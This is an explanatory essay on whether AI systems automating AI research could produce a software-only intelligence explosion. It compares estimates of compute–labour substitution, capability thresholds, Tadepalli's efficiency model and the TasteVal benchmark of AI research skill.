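A researcher with more time to think can choose experiments more carefully, try ideas on smaller models, or predict a result instead of running the test. Economists describe how far this can go with the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for AI research. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

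dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the computing power used for research, and *L* is research labour. The function *F* combines *K* and *L* into research effort. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for people duplicating each other's work. If *φ* is below 1, each percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. *θ* is a constant.

The elasticity, *σ*, determines the shape of *F*. The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases while computing power stays fixed, assuming both inputs start with equal weight.

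| Elasticity | 10× the labour | 100× the labour | 1,000× the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 1.998× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | 330× |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the function is identical to Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up, so effort can at most double. Effort has an upper limit only when the elasticity is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that someone invents an AI able to replace a human researcher and runs it on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, so research labour grows along with *A*. Growth becomes explosive only if

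- φ > 1, when σ is below 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, when σ equals 1
- φ + λ > 1, when σ is above 1,

where *γ* is the weight of computing power in research effort. When *σ* is below 1, computing power caps research effort, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find. A fixed group of human researchers would then make ever faster progress without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When *σ* is above 1, the number of AI researchers only has to grow faster than the problems get harder.

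To estimate *σ*, they looked at what AI companies buy. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that minimises its costs will respond by using more of it per researcher. The easier the substitution, the larger the response:

ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant.

They fitted this to 27 firm-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, a 10% fall in the relative price of computing leads a company to use about 31% more of it per employee. Labour and computing would then be good substitutes, and a software-only explosion would be possible.

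When they measured computing power by the number of experiments it allows at close to the scale of the largest models, the estimate fell sharply to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell. A single operation became cheaper relative to wages, but experiments near the scale of the largest models became more expensive, and companies kept paying for them.

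### The weak data behind both estimates

The weakest figure is the estimate of research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of that equation, which helps explain how 27 rough data points can produce a fit of 98%.

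The assumed ratio of research compute to training compute, one third, is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which would make the ratio nine. An error by the same factor every year wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a change in the true ratio over time would.

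The other data have problems too. The staff counts include people who don't do research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu partly guessed which chips each company used. They ran several checks and describe the results as qualitatively similar. But when they changed how they calculated computing prices, the higher estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the dividing line of 1, though not significantly. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would cap research effort at about 325 times its starting level, which would still allow a very large acceleration.

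Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding training compute to the equation completely changed the elasticity, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power would provide a better answer. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but admit it would be expensive. They suggest using AI labour to reduce the cost, or instead asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

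### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for research effort. They follow one round of the software loop and multiply three responses. Progress keeps accelerating, with no growth in chips or human staff, if

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so they assume that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. To sustain the loop, a 4.5-point gain in capability has to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point (nearer 17% if the gains compound point by point).

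Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The actual response seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, whereas reaching the threshold would have taken at least a ninefold gain. Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research.

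But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Keeping the paper's other figures the same gives these thresholds:

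| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 42% |
| 3× (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5× | 13% |
| 10× | 7% |

At tenfold a year, the rough estimate of 9% would already exceed the threshold. The conclusion that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration therefore depends on a number that researchers know only very roughly.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems may improve rapidly at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as making a training program faster, but less at other work. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster while the effects on the economy lagged.

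### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating AI research as a single quantity. In the usual models, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

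His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on those tasks. With chips and human staff fixed, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. The tasks that still need people limit the pace of research if only efficiency improves. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

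The human tasks set a ceiling on research effort. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, effort can rise by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where *α* is the automated share and *σ* is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and no task can replace any other (*σ* = 0), the ceiling is ten, exactly as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, it is about 370. A slow tenth of the work is therefore a much weaker constraint if researchers can partly work around it, for instance by doing more of what is easy and less of what is slow.

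Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, to estimate how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The strict cutoff is a strong assumption, since a long task may be easy to check and a short one may require rare judgement.

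He then compares both kinds of progress with the growth of research inputs, after removing the part of time-horizon growth due to more computing power. The resulting returns have to exceed 1. For capability he gets 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency he gets

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07,

with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling of cumulative research thus makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, so the supply of AI labour grows very slightly faster than the problems get harder. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws. He cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

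A return barely above 1 would also make the explosion slow. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and efficiency first doubles in nine months. With a return of 1.07, each doubling takes about 4% less time than the one before, and efficiency reaches infinity after about 17 years. With a return of 2.52, this takes a little over two years. With a return below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The margin of error of one measurement covers most of the range of returns that people care about.

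Other estimates don't narrow the range much. The time-horizon model of Whitfill and colleagues implies a similar ratio of about 0.95, and published estimates that Tadepalli collected run from 0.8 to 4. The estimates near 1 don't independently confirm one another, because they divide similar estimates of algorithmic progress by similar growth in research inputs.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His results therefore show whether AI labour could sustain an explosion if computing power for experiments were not a constraint.

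### How well AI systems do research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured AI systems' research ability more directly, by testing how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model worked on eight tasks, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. The model described each experiment to a separate AI agent, which wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 GPU and reported back. Each attempt had 40 hours of GPU time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two trying each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

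Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. These results weaken the objection from scarce computing power, because a researcher who halves the computing power needed by choosing better experiments gets the same result from the same chip in half the time. Extra thinking may also increase efficiency. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient, although the interval includes no gain.

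The quality of the models' final solutions, relative to the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but the experts invented nothing new either, so the test may have left little room for invention. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, but it would matter if it were real, because research rarely has a clear scoring method.

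All eight tasks fit on one GPU, so they can show that good judgement reduces the number of small experiments needed, but not whether it can replace experiments at the scale of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this second question.

AI companies also report that their models do established kinds of research with little help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic says that Claude can handle incremental work between major changes of approach. These are the companies' own accounts, but they fit the TasteVal results reasonably well. Current models are good at applying and combining known methods, but there is much less evidence that they can find important new ones.

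Known methods may run out, which could limit a software-only explosion. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR study in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People could keep finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. A million such agents might quickly use up the easy improvements and then stall. If models learn to invent methods as fast as they have learned to choose experiments, this limit may not last long.

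### If computing power stopped growing

The models imply very different futures for a developer whose computing power stays flat.

| Model | Effect of flat computing power |
|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons | Progress continues but keeps slowing |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | An explosion is possible if AI labour grows faster than problems get harder |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier-scale experiments | Extra AI researchers add almost nothing, and progress slows |
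| Cunningham and colleagues | Progress slows at 9% per ECI point and accelerates above 15% |
| Tadepalli | Progress accelerates in 49% of draws |

The time-horizon model predicts a severe slowdown. Suppose algorithms start out improving 3.5-fold a year, and doubling the computing power for experiments doubles the rate of discovery (*λ* = 1). With the paper's other values, algorithms would become about 12 times as efficient in ten years, compared with roughly 280,000 times if the original pace continued. The time horizon would only triple. But the model assumes that extra AI labour can't help, which is the point in dispute.

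Flat computing power could also limit progress in a way that most of these models ignore. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past algorithmic gains appeared only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help until *A* reaches *T*, after which capability stays at *T*² however good the algorithms become. A brilliant AI researcher could then discover methods that nobody had enough chips to use.

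They also give a reason why the outcome might not be this bad. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large training runs. If they expected no more chips, people or AI systems would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers with little computing power already do to some extent.
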